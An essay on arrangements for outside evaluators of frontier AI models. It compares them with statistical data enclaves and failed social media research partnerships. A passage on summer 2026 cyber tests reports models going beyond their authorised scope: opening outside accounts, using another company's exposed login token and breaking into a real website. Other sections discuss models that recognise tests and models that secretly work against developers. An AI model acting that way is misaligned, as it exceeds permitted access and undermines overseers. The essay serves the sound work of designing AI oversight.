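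Membership is a poor way to protect dangerous information. Thousands of people can share unfinished ATLAS results because a leak would cause little more than embarrassment. If a team finds that a model can help someone make a pathogen more contagious, perhaps ten people should know the details, however much service work the others have done. Membership also puts trade secrets at risk, because members can leave. A researcher who joins a rival AI company could take a training method worth a great deal, while a physicist who moves from ATLAS to CMS takes little of commercial value. The laboratory could let members run experiments on training records without reading them, though members would then lose some of the shared knowledge that makes membership useful.

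### Secrecy with an expiry date

A team that waited months for deep access has a fair claim to publish first, but companies retire models too soon for the 12-month exclusive period used for Webb telescope data. In the invented laboratory's timetable, a team finishes its work in week 31 of a model's 52-week life. A six-month exclusive period would end in week 57, after the model was retired. A three-month period would end in week 44, leaving other teams eight weeks to repeat the experiment. A team that found a serious danger would have to report it to the company immediately and could keep only its claim to credit for the finding.

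What the company keeps secret could also have a release date. STScI's rule seems a better model than CERN's because it makes data public automatically and requires the team to justify any delay to someone else. CERN lets each experiment withhold data while it is still analysing them. An AI company with the same exception could always cite an ongoing analysis as a reason to delay release.

Expiry dates work when information becomes less sensitive over time. A company's schedule for releasing a model is worthless to rivals once the model is out, but a training method may remain valuable because the company uses it in several later models. Instructions for making a weapon could be as dangerous in ten years as they are now. A method for defeating safeguards may become harmless when the company fixes the flaw, but only if no other model shares it. For information that may stay sensitive, the expiry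 date should trigger an outside review, and the reviewers could release the details, keep them secret until another date or publish only the conclusion.

### Charging for secrecy

The light sources' rule would suit an AI company's customers. A bank that wanted to test a model on its own confidential records could pay the full cost, while academics who promised to publish would get free access. The public would lose little if the bank kept its results private.

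The rule works less well when the AI company itself wants the secrecy, because it would be paying the fee to itself. The money would have to go elsewhere, for example to a fund for other evaluations. A fee that only recovers costs would also be far too low. Suppose a 12-week place costs $300,000 in computing and staff time, and the company expects an unfavourable report to cost it $50 million in sales. It would pay the fee to keep the report secret. A higher fee would mainly favour the richest companies, and people would still be exposed to the undisclosed danger. The programme should therefore not sell secrecy about safety findings.

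If access is free only to teams that publish, a university team that agrees to withhold dangerous details, such as a recipe for a toxin, could be charged for access. The programme would have to waive the charge whenever independent reviewers asked for the details to stay secret.

### Two teams on one question

For its most important safety questions, the laboratory could give places to two teams that work separately and submit sealed answers. In the AuditBench example, a clean result from one investigation with the best tool still left a 30% chance of a flaw. Clean results from two investigations would lower that to about 15% if their misses were unrelated, but would leave it at 30% if both always missed the same flaws.

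The teams should therefore differ as much as ATLAS and CMS do. One might prompt the model and the other probe its activations, with different software and no shared staff. They would still depend on the company for the model and the interface, just as the ATLAS and CMS detectors depend on the same accelerator. If the company accidentally supplied the wrong version, both teams would test it, and their agreement would be misleading.

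A hidden test could show how often teams miss flaws in a model. In 2010 a few physicists secretly added a false signal to the data of the gravitational-wave detectors LIGO and Virgo, and their colleagues analysed it and drafted a paper before learning that it was false. An outside body could likewise secretly include a copy of a model with a planted flaw among the models that teams study. If a team missed that flaw and found none in the real model, it would have to report the second result with much less confidence.

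Assigning two teams to the same question would take two of the laboratory's 20 places and twice the staff time, so the laboratory could do this for only a few questions a year. Trade secrets would be at somewhat greater risk, but both teams could use the same protected interface. Dangerous findings are harder to duplicate safely, because a second full investigation doubles the number of people who might learn how to cause harm. In those cases, the second team could rerun the first team's test on the company's servers and see only the scores. This would catch errors in how the first team ran the test but would probably miss a flaw in the test's design.

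## Building a secure place to work

Researchers with deep access to a model need somewhere to run experiments without being able to take away the weights or other secrets. Statistical agencies have faced the same problem for decades with tax returns and medical records. They use secure enclaves, which are controlled settings where researchers can work on sensitive material but cannot remove it. Someone inspects all results for secrets before they leave the enclave, a step called an output check.

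### The Five Safes

Staff at the UK's Office for National Statistics devised the Five Safes in the early 2000s to explain how their laboratory for confidential data worked, and many agencies and health services have since adopted it. It divides the decision to grant access into five questions:

- Safe projects: is this a proper use of the data?
- Safe people: will these researchers follow the rules?
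- Safe settings: does the workplace prevent theft and misuse?
- Safe data: how much harm could the material do if it got out?
- Safe outputs: could a reader work out a secret from the published results?

An agency that is strict on one question can be more lenient on another. It can show vetted researchers detailed tax records in a locked room, or it can remove names and rare details and let anyone download the rest. Facebook relied heavily on safe data when it added random noise to a dataset of shared links, a technique called differential privacy. If an agency is as strict as possible on all five questions, its facility will be very safe, but hardly anyone will be able to use it.

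### An economist at a federal data centre

The US Census Bureau and its partners run more than 30 Federal Statistical Research Data Centers, mostly at universities. An economist might use confidential business records at one of these centers to find out whether small firms that export pay higher wages.

The economist discusses the idea with the centre's administrator and applies through a website that the federal statistical agencies share. A project that uses Census Bureau data must benefit the Bureau's own work, for example by revealing errors in a survey. If the records include tax information, the tax authority must also agree. The economist would be sensible to allow at least six months for approval.

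Vetting can take another two or three months, though some of it may overlap with the review. The Bureau takes fingerprints and checks the economist's background. Foreign researchers must normally have lived in the US for three of the past five years. The economist then completes training and swears to protect the data for life. Breaking that oath can bring five years in prison and a $250,000 fine.

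Researchers work in a locked room, at a terminal that shows a remote desktop. The data stay on the Bureau's servers, and the terminal has no internet connection. Researchers need help from staff even to add a software package. Many partner universities pay for their own researchers, but outsiders may have to pay a fee, which can be around $20,000 a year.

To take a table home, the economist must state how many firms each number is based on. Staff look for figures that one or two large firms dominate. They also round the counts, so 1,234 firms becomes 1,200 and any count below 15 becomes "fewer than 15". Then they compare the table with earlier releases, because if one table gives the total sales of 20 firms and another gives the total for 19 of them, anyone can subtract to find the sales of the twentieth. A check can take days or weeks, so researchers learn to request only the results they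 need.

The UK's Secure Research Service has a similar process, but it accredits researchers for five years after a short course and a test. An accredited researcher who starts a second project needs approval only for that project. The service is free, and some institutions let researchers connect from their own offices.

### Three technical designs

The data centre uses the oldest design, a locked room or remote desktop. Researchers can see the records and explore them freely but cannot copy the files. They could still memorise something or, when working remotely, photograph the screen. The holder runs the computers and can watch everything researchers do on them.

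OpenSAFELY lets researchers analyse family doctors' records for about 58 million people in England without seeing the records themselves. A team led from the University of Oxford launched it in 2020 to study Covid-19. Researchers write their code using randomly generated dummy patients. OpenSAFELY then runs the code on the real records, which stay with the companies that store them for doctors. Researchers see only the resulting tables and charts, after trained staff have checked them. A public log lists every run, and researchers must eventually publish their code.

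That log makes it hard to try 20 analyses and report only the most striking one. The main drawback is that dummy patients lack the odd errors of real records, so a researcher who can't browse the real data may not notice that a clinic entered heights in the wrong unit. NDIF's service for open-weight models works on the same principle.

Confidential computing uses hardware to keep data encrypted while a computer is processing it. Ordinary encryption protects files in storage and in transit, but the computer has to decrypt them to use them, and whoever controls the machine can then read them. Some newer processors also encrypt the working memory, with keys that never leave the chip. The protected area is called a trusted execution environment. The chip also produces a signed statement of which program it has loaded, so outsiders can check the program before sending it any data.

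An AI company and an evaluator could use this to test a model without either seeing the other's material. They would first agree on a program that puts test questions to the model and reports a score. The company would then send its model and the evaluator would send its questions, both encrypted. Each would release its decryption key only after the chip had confirmed that it was running the agreed program.

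| Design | What it protects | Whom the researcher must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Locked room or remote desktop | The holder's files, against copying | The holder, which can watch the work and choose what appears on the screen |
| Code sent to the data | The files and the individual records in them | The holder, to run the code as written on the right data |
| Confidential computing | The holder's files and the researcher's tests | The chip maker, the authors of the agreed program and anyone who can physically reach the machine |

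Confidential computing has a serious weakness against anyone with physical access to the hardware. In 2025, academics showed that equipment costing less than $1,000, attached between the processor and its memory, could extract secrets from the latest protected systems by Intel and AMD. An AI company that hosts the evaluation in its own data centre has this kind of access. Evaluators also can't use confidential computing alone to confirm that the company supplied the model it sells. The company would have to publish a digital fingerprint of the deployed version, which the evaluator could compare with the fingerprint of the model in the machine.

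### Meta's clean room

The Meta Content Library, which opened in late 2023, shows how a privately owned enclave can frustrate its users. It holds public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Researchers at universities and non-profits apply to ICPSR, a data archive at the University of Michigan, so Meta does not judge the proposals. Their institutions must also accept Meta's terms.

Successful applicants can search the posts through a web page or analyse them in a clean room, a remote workspace with standard programming tools. They can download posts from larger accounts, but the rest must stay in the clean room, and staff check any results that researchers export. A weekly allowance limits how many posts they can retrieve. ICPSR has charged teams $1,000 to start a project in its version of the clean room and $371 a month after that.

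Researchers soon complained. Most commercial newsrooms were not eligible, although many had used CrowdTangle, the older tool that Meta closed in August 2024. People who study misinformation often label posts by hand, compare platforms and show examples to other specialists, which is awkward when posts can't leave the secure environment and outside data and software are hard to bring in. Meta has a reasonable privacy argument, since people delete posts and bulk copies would make those people easier to monitor. But many researchers found the restrictions excessive because users could already see each of these posts on the platform.

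Meta let others choose which applicants got access but kept control of the tools, and a fair application process doesn't help a researcher whose method won't run in the workspace. An AI company should therefore let a few outside teams try their real code in its secure workspace before it opens the first call for proposals.

### What could leak from a model

Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, list what an AI company has to fear from outside access. They wrote it for RUSI, a British defence think tank, with support from Google, and consulted 39 experts from AI companies, evaluators and the security field. Their taxonomy has seven categories of risk:

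- model theft: someone copies the weights or trains an imitation on the model's answers
- capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model
- model manipulation: someone alters the model, for instance by adding a backdoor
- safety bypass: someone tricks the model into ignoring its safeguards
- accidental exposure: someone leaks material by mistake
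- credential compromise: an attacker steals an evaluator's login
- access persistence: an account stays open after the project ends

A further category, weaponisation, covers the harm someone could then do with the model. The Access-Risk Matrix rates each kind of access against all eight categories. A "high" rating means the access is a main route to the harm, and "medium" means it helps substantially.

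| Kind of access | High | Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and answers | Safety bypass | Theft, weaponisation, credentials, persistence |
| Reading the model's internals | Theft, accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, weaponisation, credentials |
| Changing the internals | Manipulation, safety bypass, weaponisation, persistence | Theft, accidental exposure, credentials |
| Settings and standing instructions | None | Safety bypass, accidental exposure, credentials, persistence |
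| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental exposure | Manipulation, weaponisation, credentials |
| Evaluation data and results | Accidental exposure | Reconstruction, safety bypass, credentials |
| The model's tools and connections | Persistence | Safety bypass |
| Computing infrastructure | Credentials, persistence | Theft, manipulation, weaponisation, accidental exposure |

The matrix is useful because it separates reading from writing. A team that only reads activations can't plant a backdoor, so the company doesn't need to guard against one from that team. The matrix also shows that ordinary logins matter at every level. Many of the remedies are standard office security, such as accounts that expire automatically and hardware login keys.

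The ratings are expert judgements that Hurel and colleagues call indicative. Some look doubtful. For example, the matrix gives no persistence rating for reading a model's internals, although a forgotten account that could still read the weights would be alarming. The evidence is also thin, since most of the incidents cited did not involve outside evaluators. The closest precedent is from 2023, when Meta sent copies of its LLaMA model to approved researchers and the full weights appeared on a file-sharing network. An enclave avoids sending out copies.

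The controls are technical, procedural or contractual. The company is responsible for the technical ones, including trusted execution environments and workspaces from which nobody can export files. The company and the evaluator share responsibility for most of the others, such as security training and deadlines for reporting a dangerous ability.

### Pilots with real evaluators

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tested sending code to somebody else's system. It let outside researchers study recommendation algorithms at LinkedIn and the video site Dailymotion without receiving the underlying data. In 2024 it worked with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute on an evaluation inside a trusted execution environment, using harmless stand-ins for the secret model and the secret questions.

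The 2024 pilot showed that the method can work, but not how well it would work with a very large model or with research that changes direction halfway through. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* notes that all parties still had to be online at the same time, and warns that privacy tools of this kind need to become more efficient at large computations before companies can rely on them widely.

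Government institutes have mostly tested models in other ways. In July 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation looked for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that acts on a user's behalf, in what OpenAI called a new kind of collaboration. The UK institute builds simulated computer networks and instructs models to break into them. Those tests went wrong in summer 2026, and the Five Safes, designed for data that just sit on a server, had not prepared anyone for the failure.

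On August 4, OpenAI (2026) published an account of a test that the UK institute had started on July 25. The institute had turned off the cyber safety filters and given the models internet access so that they could download tools as a real attacker would. It told the models which networks they could attack but gave them no explicit rules for using the internet. It later identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test. Two involved OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, whose actions included opening accounts with outside services and using a login token that another company's model had left exposed. On July 28 the institute's monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and staff contained the activity within about an hour.

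Irregular, a security company that tests models for OpenAI, had a simpler failure. It told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfigured environment gave them access. In one exercise, the fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, so the model broke into the real site.

OpenAI responded by promising to review its approach to third-party testing. The review would cover how the company identifies higher-risk tests, agrees their scope and decides on requests for internet access or weaker safeguards. It would also cover isolation, login credentials, monitoring, when to stop a test and whom to notify. The announcement contained no finished rules. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in September OpenAI asked outside assessors to examine, among other things, how its agents interact with access controls and isolated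 test environments.

The stricter arrangements that followed in November were for embedded evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire. Apollo Research looks for models that secretly work against their developers, and Goodfire studies models' internals. The protocols include a secure on-site environment. It is unclear how much of this came out of the August review.

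Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives enough detail to compare its six-week project with the Five Safes. The project is a review of OpenAI's alignment tests. OpenAI approves the people and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The setting is OpenAI's offices and devices. The data include a handful of models, their raw reasoning text and many transcripts, and OpenAI decides whether to grant requests for more. For outputs, OpenAI can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI.

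OpenAI therefore controls or strongly influences all five, which no university does at a federal data centre. Transluce did keep the right to report publicly, and will disclose what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people inside OpenAI for four months. Critics quoted in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) objected mainly to limits on conversation. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the assessors can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people. The critics have a point, because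 staff can tell an outsider which questions nobody thought to ask. A statistical agency loses little by keeping economists out of its employees' chat, but evaluators come to an AI company partly to assess how it behaves.

### One study through the Five Safes

Suppose a team at the invented laboratory wants to know whether the model's activations differ between a safety test and ordinary use, and whether any difference affects its behaviour. The team has 12 weeks and has written 2,000 prompts, half of them disguised tests.

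The outside panel has already approved the project, so the enclave's staff only need to check that the experiment can run. The approval should let the team freely rewrite prompts and try other layers of the network. The team would have to return to the panel only for a new kind of access, such as training records. Without this freedom, the team would have to apply again to follow up on every surprising result.

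The three researchers have passed a background check and a short course on handling secrets. Their accounts close automatically after week 12. The laboratory asks whether they have recently worked for rival companies, but not whether they have criticised it in public.

The team works remotely through an interface that lets them read and alter activations but never sends out weights. The model has no internet access, because this version lacks refusal training and the team doesn't need the model to act outside the test. After Irregular's mistake, the staff should check that isolation themselves before the study starts by trying to reach an outside website from inside the enclave.

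The team needs the model's standing instructions and a record of which filters are running, but not users' conversations or the training data. The rest of the effort goes into the output check.

| What the team wants to take out | Main risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Charts and accuracy figures | Small, unless the file behind a chart contains thousands of raw values | Leave the same day |
| The team's own prompts | A few may show how to defeat safeguards | Leave, except for harmful ones, which wait for a fix or an outside review |
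| The model's answers | Dangerous instructions; material for training an imitation | A few hundred leave after screening |
| Activations | Someone might partly reconstruct the model | Stay, though averages may leave |
| The trained probe | Someone able to alter the model could use it to hide signs that the model recognises tests | Stays, for other approved teams to use |
| Analysis code | Details of the company's internal systems | Leaves once the team has removed those details |

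Most of these can be told apart by size alone. If the team records 10 layers for prompts of 500 tokens each, with 16,000 numbers per token in each layer, the activations fill about 320 gigabytes. The charts might fill one megabyte. A limit of 10 megabytes a week would let the team take out everything a journal requires. At that rate, smuggling out the weights of a two-terabyte model would take more than 3,800 years.

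A size limit won't stop secrets that fit in a sentence, such as an unusual training method or a phrase that switches off a safeguard, so someone has to read the material to catch them. Statistical agencies can count the firms behind a number and apply a threshold, but AI companies have no equally simple test for whether a chart reveals a design choice. The checkers will need technical knowledge and a written list of what counts as secret. Without the list, a cautious checker will probably hold back anything unfamiliar.

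The activations and the probe should stay in the enclave at least until other teams have had a chance to repeat the work by running the published code on the same material. OpenSAFELY makes its studies checkable in a similar way.

### When the company is watching

The company can get a copy of the researchers' tests from an enclave's logs. Staff could then train the next model to pass the 1,000 disguised tests in the example, deliberately or by accidentally adding old logs to a training set, and the researchers might never find out.

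*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that current arrangements protect evaluators particularly badly and considers cryptography and special hardware as remedies. The RUSI framework is weak on protecting evaluators because it recommends recording and reviewing their sessions, and its categories mainly cover harm that outsiders might do to a developer.

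The logs should stay on, since monitoring is how the UK institute discovered what its models were doing, but they should be split into two kinds of record. The company's security staff would see how much data moved, which accounts were active and whether the model had contacted anything outside. The text of the prompts would go to an outside custodian, which would open it only after an alarm and would tell the researchers that it had done so. The company would still own the computers, so it could probably read the prompts if it tried hard enough. Moving the work to a third party's data centre would solve that problem, but the company would then have to put its weights on someone else's computers.

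### Output checks that block bad news

The economist's output checker has no reason to care whether exporters pay higher wages, but an AI company's checker may care a great deal whether a chart shows that the model cheats when it doesn't detect a test. The checker could easily call that chart commercially sensitive, and the researchers couldn't show anyone the evidence that it wasn't.

Apollo's agreement addresses part of this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its terms: OpenAI may ask to remove confidential evidence, but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". The output check also covers what people say. Apollo can't publish what it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can prove it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo may say so. The confirmation rule protects the company against misquoted gossip,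 but it puts evaluators at a disadvantage when their only evidence is what somebody told them.

The invented laboratory could remove some of the temptation by hiding the meaning of results from the checker. The team could label the lines on a chart "A" and "B" instead of "test" and "ordinary use", since those labels don't affect whether the chart reveals the number of layers in a network. This wouldn't work for text, because anyone who reads it can see the finding. For text, the checker should have to name the item on the secrets list that applies, and an outside reviewer with access to the enclave should be able to overrule the decision.

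### Delays that outlast the model

Statistical records keep their value for years, so an economist can tolerate a slow enclave. On the invented laboratory's timetable, a team finishes in week 31 of a model's 52-week life. If approval and vetting took six months, as they easily can at a federal data centre, the same team would finish in week 51, a week before the laboratory retired the model.

Slow output checks add to this. A team that needs three rounds of results, each depending on the last, would lose nine of its 12 weeks if every check took three weeks and the team had to wait for it. Teams should be able to see their own results inside the enclave immediately, as OpenSAFELY's users can, so that only publication waits for the check.

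The British practice of accrediting people for several years would save the most time. A laboratory could vet a pool of perhaps 100 researchers before it knew which of them would win places, and several companies could accept the same accreditation. The laboratory could release routine charts automatically if they stayed within the size limit and used a standard format. It could set a deadline of, say, three working days for checking everything else. If its checker missed the deadline, the outside reviewer would decide, because automatic release could let out a dangerous detail. The laboratory would have to extend the team's 12 weeks by any time lost to a late check and keep the model running until the extension ended.

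## Why social media research programmes failed

Even a well-run enclave is useless if the company never provides the promised data, provides faulty data or closes the enclave halfway through a study. All three have happened to social media researchers. Most of their programmes had capable researchers and sensible rules for choosing them, so the programmes' failures help show what else can go wrong.

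### A commission between Facebook and the researchers

In March 2018, journalists revealed that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained information on tens of millions of Facebook users from an academic who had collected the data through an app. Within days, Gary King of Harvard and Nathaniel Persily of Stanford were planning a new kind of partnership with Facebook.

*A New Model for Industry–Academic Partnerships* (King and Persily, 2019) addresses a conflict between access to company data and freedom to publish. Academics who work inside a company as consultants can see everything they need but usually can't publish without its approval, while academics who stay outside can publish freely but don't get the data. The paper proposes giving the access to one group and the freedom to publish to another.

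The first group was a commission called Social Science One. Its core members, all senior academics, would sign confidentiality agreements, ask Facebook whatever they liked and give up the right to publish what they learned. They would use their knowledge to decide which questions outsiders could answer and which data to request. The second group consisted of independent researchers, who would apply for the data, go through peer review and publish without Facebook's approval. Eight charitable foundations with differing politics would pay for the research. If Facebook broke the agreement, the commission had to say so publicly, without asking permission.

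Facebook kept some control over the research. It chose the commission's two heads jointly with the foundations, agreed the general topic, and could stop a project that threatened users' privacy, its trade secrets or its position in a lawsuit. It also wanted the research to cover only future elections. The main dataset starts in January 2017, two months after the US election that had caused much of the concern.

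That dataset was to cover web links (URLs) that people had shared on Facebook, with counts of how many users had viewed, clicked or shared each one. King and Persily expected the work to take two months. By August 2019, more than a year later, 83 researchers had won grants but had only part of the promised data, and some could not do the research they had proposed. According to *Statement from Social Science Research Council President Alondra Nelson* (Nelson, 2019), the foundations gave Facebook until September 30 to deliver the data and recommended winding the project down if it did not. Nelson's council, which administered the grants, promised to pay the researchers in full either way.

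Facebook missed the deadline. In December, Social Science One's *Public statement from the Co-Chairs and European Advisory Committee* (2019) stated that academics still did not have adequate access. Researchers had received a reduced "URL light" dataset, which the European advisers considered "extremely limited in scientific value". The foundations withdrew, and Social Science One and Facebook carried on without them. Facebook released the full dataset of 38 million links in February 2020.

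King and Persily's *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research*, which announced the release, attributed most of the 20-month delay to negotiations about privacy law. Facebook sometimes argued that European law and its settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) prevented outsiders from analysing individuals' records, even without names. King and Persily disagreed, but acknowledged that it was Facebook that had paid a $5 billion fine after the Cambridge Analytica scandal. Facebook also had to build much of the necessary security and data processing from scratch.

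The design failed to ensure that researchers received the data. According to King and Persily, Facebook kept its promise not to interfere in the choice of researchers or the publication of results. The commission did its duty by criticising the company in public, but it could not make Facebook hand over the data. The foundations' only sanction was to stop paying for research that Facebook had little commercial reason to want. An AI company could avoid the worst of these problems by settling the legal questions and building the research interface before it invites applications.

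The commission was also more elaborate than some kinds of data required. In *Alternatives to Social Science One*, Levi and Rajala (2020) thought it reasonable for highly sensitive records about individuals, but not necessarily for everything a company holds. Similarly, an AI company would not need a commission to release the results of old, harmless tests.

### What the privacy noise did

Facebook's lawyers accepted the release only after the company had applied differential privacy, which uses random noise to limit how much anyone can learn about one person from a published result. Kifer, Messing and colleagues (2020), in *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems*, give the standard definition. A procedure M is differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's records, and for any set S of possible results,

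Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Including a person's records can make any result only slightly more likely. The number ε (epsilon) sets the limit on this increase, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. The number δ (delta) is a tiny allowance for cases in which the limit fails.

Facebook used a weaker version in which D and D′ differ by one action, such as one person sharing one link. For example, a link entered the dataset only if its count of public shares was above 100 after Facebook added random noise. The noise was equally likely to be positive or negative and changed the count by five on average. A link with exactly 100 shares needed noise above zero, which had a 50% chance, and a link with 99 shares needed noise above one, which had a 40.9% chance. The first probability is 1.22 times the second, and 1.22 is e^0.2, so this step protects a single share with an ε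 of 0.2.

Suppose you know that 99 other people shared a link and think it equally likely that Alice did or didn't. Finding the link in the dataset should raise your estimate that she shared it from 50% to only 55%, so she can plausibly deny it.

Facebook also added noise to the counts of views, clicks and other actions, which caused researchers more trouble. For each country, it split a link's counts by three gender categories, seven age groups and 31 months, giving 651 separate numbers. If the noise in each number has a standard deviation (typical size) of 10, the sum of all 651 has a typical error of about 255, even after much of the noise cancels out. An error of that size hardly matters for a link with 10,000 shares, but it makes the count for a link with 300 shares almost worthless.

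Researchers could reduce this error by adding up fewer cells. According to the *URL Shares FAQ* from Meta, Facebook's parent company, most activity happens within a month of a link first appearing. Adding up only one month's 21 numbers would cut the typical error in the example to about 46. The FAQ also warns that some links appear to have a negative number of views, and that ignoring the noise is usually a mistake.

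Besides making results less precise, noise can make a real relationship between two variables look weaker or stronger than it is, or even reverse its direction (Evans and King, 2022, *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*). Evans and King developed corrections for averages and for linear regression, a common method of measuring such relationships. The corrected estimates are valid but have wider margins of error. King and Persily compared the result to working with a large sample instead of the whole population, which social scientists routinely do.

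That comparison holds for broad patterns. Giglietto and Marino could still use the dataset in *Beyond the Share Button* (2026) to study how sharing affected the audience of 130,448 widely circulated links. The dataset is less useful for studying disinformation campaigns, which may involve only a few links or a small group of users. King and Persily themselves warned that some valid questions might become impossible to answer.

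Some researchers thought the protection was excessive, especially since CrowdTangle, another Facebook tool, showed exact reaction counts for public posts. The setting was strict. According to *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, by the blogger Ted, 99% of users had an ε of 0.41 for all their actions of one type, such as likes, while Apple uses an ε of 4 for one day of data on people's emoji choices. Facebook's caution protected users and reduced its legal risk, but the loss of precision mostly hurt researchers. An AI company that plans to blur its data should first give applicants an artificial dataset with the same amount of noise, so they can test whether their method still works.

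### Half the users were missing

In September 2021, Facebook told researchers that the US data were wrong. The data covered only users whose activity on political pages had revealed their leanings, about half of the US total, as Alba (2021) reported in *Facebook sent flawed data to misinformation researchers*. The full dataset had been available for 19 months, and researchers had already published papers based on it. Bailey, Gregersen and Roesner had to add a note to their study, *Interactions with Potential Mis/Disinformation URLs Among U.S. Users on Facebook, 2017-2019*, explaining that it described only half the intended population.

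Fabio Giglietto, a researcher at the University of Urbino in Italy, had found the problem by comparing the dataset with figures Facebook had published about its most popular content, according to The Independent. The numbers did not match, so he asked the company why. Facebook had begun publishing those figures only that August, and without them the error might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

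Facebook apologised by email and on a call with 47 people, according to ETCentric's *Facebook Apologizes for Providing Researchers Flawed Data* (2021). Persily, by then a former head of the commission, called the error "a fundamental breach of promises Facebook made to the research community" and said governments should force companies to share data securely.

Verification failed here. Under King and Persily's plan, the commission was supposed to assure other academics that the data were genuine, and its core members could ask Facebook anything. But they apparently didn't know to ask whether processing had dropped half the users, and the added noise made individual numbers look odd even when nothing was wrong. If Facebook had stated how many US users contributed to the data, anyone could have compared that total with its published count of US users and might have noticed the problem.

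The error mattered less than its size suggests, at least for one important measure. Allen and three colleagues had used the dataset to estimate how many of the clicks on Facebook links went to fake news. *Addendum to: Research note* (Allen, Mobius and colleagues, 2022) repeats the work with corrected data. The table gives their estimates for December 2018.

| Source of the estimate | Share of clicks going to fake news |
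|---|---|
| URLs dataset with the error | 10% |
| URLs dataset after correction | 7% |
| A representative panel of internet users | 2.5% |

The error made Facebook look worse than it was, so deliberate concealment is unlikely. The table also shows that the 100-share rule, which Facebook had disclosed from the start, distorted this estimate more than the hidden error did. People who see a fake news link are more likely to share it publicly than people who see an ordinary link, so more fake news passes the threshold. Allen and colleagues could measure this bias because they could compare Facebook's data with the panel. A researcher with only Facebook's data would have overstated the problem about threefold.

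The rule can also distort trends. *Unexpected consequences of a simple threshold* examined data from 46 countries between 2017 and 2021 and found that it rose and fell almost identically in countries with very different politics. The likely reason is that Facebook changed how it ranked posts, which changed how many links reached 100 shares. Someone studying a single country could easily have mistaken this for a change in public opinion.

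### The 2020 election studies

For its next large project, Facebook invited academics to study how its platforms affected the 2020 US presidential election. King and Persily recommended two leaders, Talia Stroud of the University of Texas and Joshua Tucker of New York University, who recruited mainly from Social Science One, according to the Annenberg School for Communication's *Annenberg Faculty and Alumni Lead Efforts*. Seventeen academics worked with Facebook's researchers. The academics could not access raw user data, so Facebook's staff ran the analyses, as CITAP's *The 2020 election on Facebook* explains.

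The rules protected the academics well in other respects. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* (Nyhan, Settle and colleagues, 2023) states that the lead academics had the final say on the analysis plan and the text. Meta could not block any result, and it did not pay the academics. Before it had the data, the team also publicly recorded what it would measure (preregistration), so neither side could later drop an inconvenient measure or search the data for a result it liked.

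The main feed experiment tested the algorithm that decides what users see first. About 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users agreed to take part. For three months from late September 2020, a randomly chosen group saw the newest posts first, while the rest kept the usual algorithm. Both groups answered surveys about politics.

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess et al., 2023) found that people with the chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms. They saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources, and on Facebook they saw less uncivil language. But their political knowledge and their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

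Nyhan and colleagues ran a second experiment over the same period with 23,377 Facebook users. They showed users fewer posts from politically like-minded friends, pages and groups, lowering those sources' share of what users saw from 53.7% to 36.2%. None of eight measures of political attitudes changed detectably. The experiment was large enough to rule out any effect above 0.12 standard deviations, which is roughly the difference between the 50th and 55th percentiles.

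These results are strong evidence that changing one person's feed for three months, during a heated campaign, had little effect on that person's opinions. They cannot show what a decade of Facebook did to American politics, or what would happen if everyone's feed changed at once. Meta nevertheless presented the studies as further evidence that its platforms' main features do not by themselves cause harmful polarisation. Tech Policy Press' *The Politics of Social Media Research* called this a straw man, because serious critics did not claim that Facebook was a primary source of political discord.

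### Independence by permission

Michael Wagner of the University of Wisconsin observed the project from the start as its independent rapporteur. He considered the research rigorous and trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement to others, because the academics had "independence by permission". Members of the project gave similar warnings in Times Higher Education's *Is Facebook election project a model for research on big tech?* (2023), but Meta wrote in *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) that the academics had been fully independent throughout.

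Academics working with Meta controlled what they did with the data, but Meta decided whether the project would happen and what data it would collect and share. Heiss and Freiling (2026), in *Addressing social media platforms' influence on academic research*, note that a platform can choose how to define a concept such as "political content" and share only data that fit the definition. Preregistration doesn't prevent this, because it fixes the analysis only after someone has chosen the question and the measures. Academics also can't request records they don't know exist. Company researchers may know about them, but *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that they have no obligation to publish their studies.

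A year later, outsiders found that Guess and colleagues had compared the chronological feed with an unusually clean version of Facebook's algorithm, without taking this into account. Around election day in November 2020, about six weeks into the experiments, Facebook had introduced dozens of emergency "break glass" measures to limit false claims of voter fraud, some of which changed the feed algorithm. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* (Bagchi et al., 2024) tracked which news links Facebook users had viewed and found that the share of views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about a quarter after the changes.

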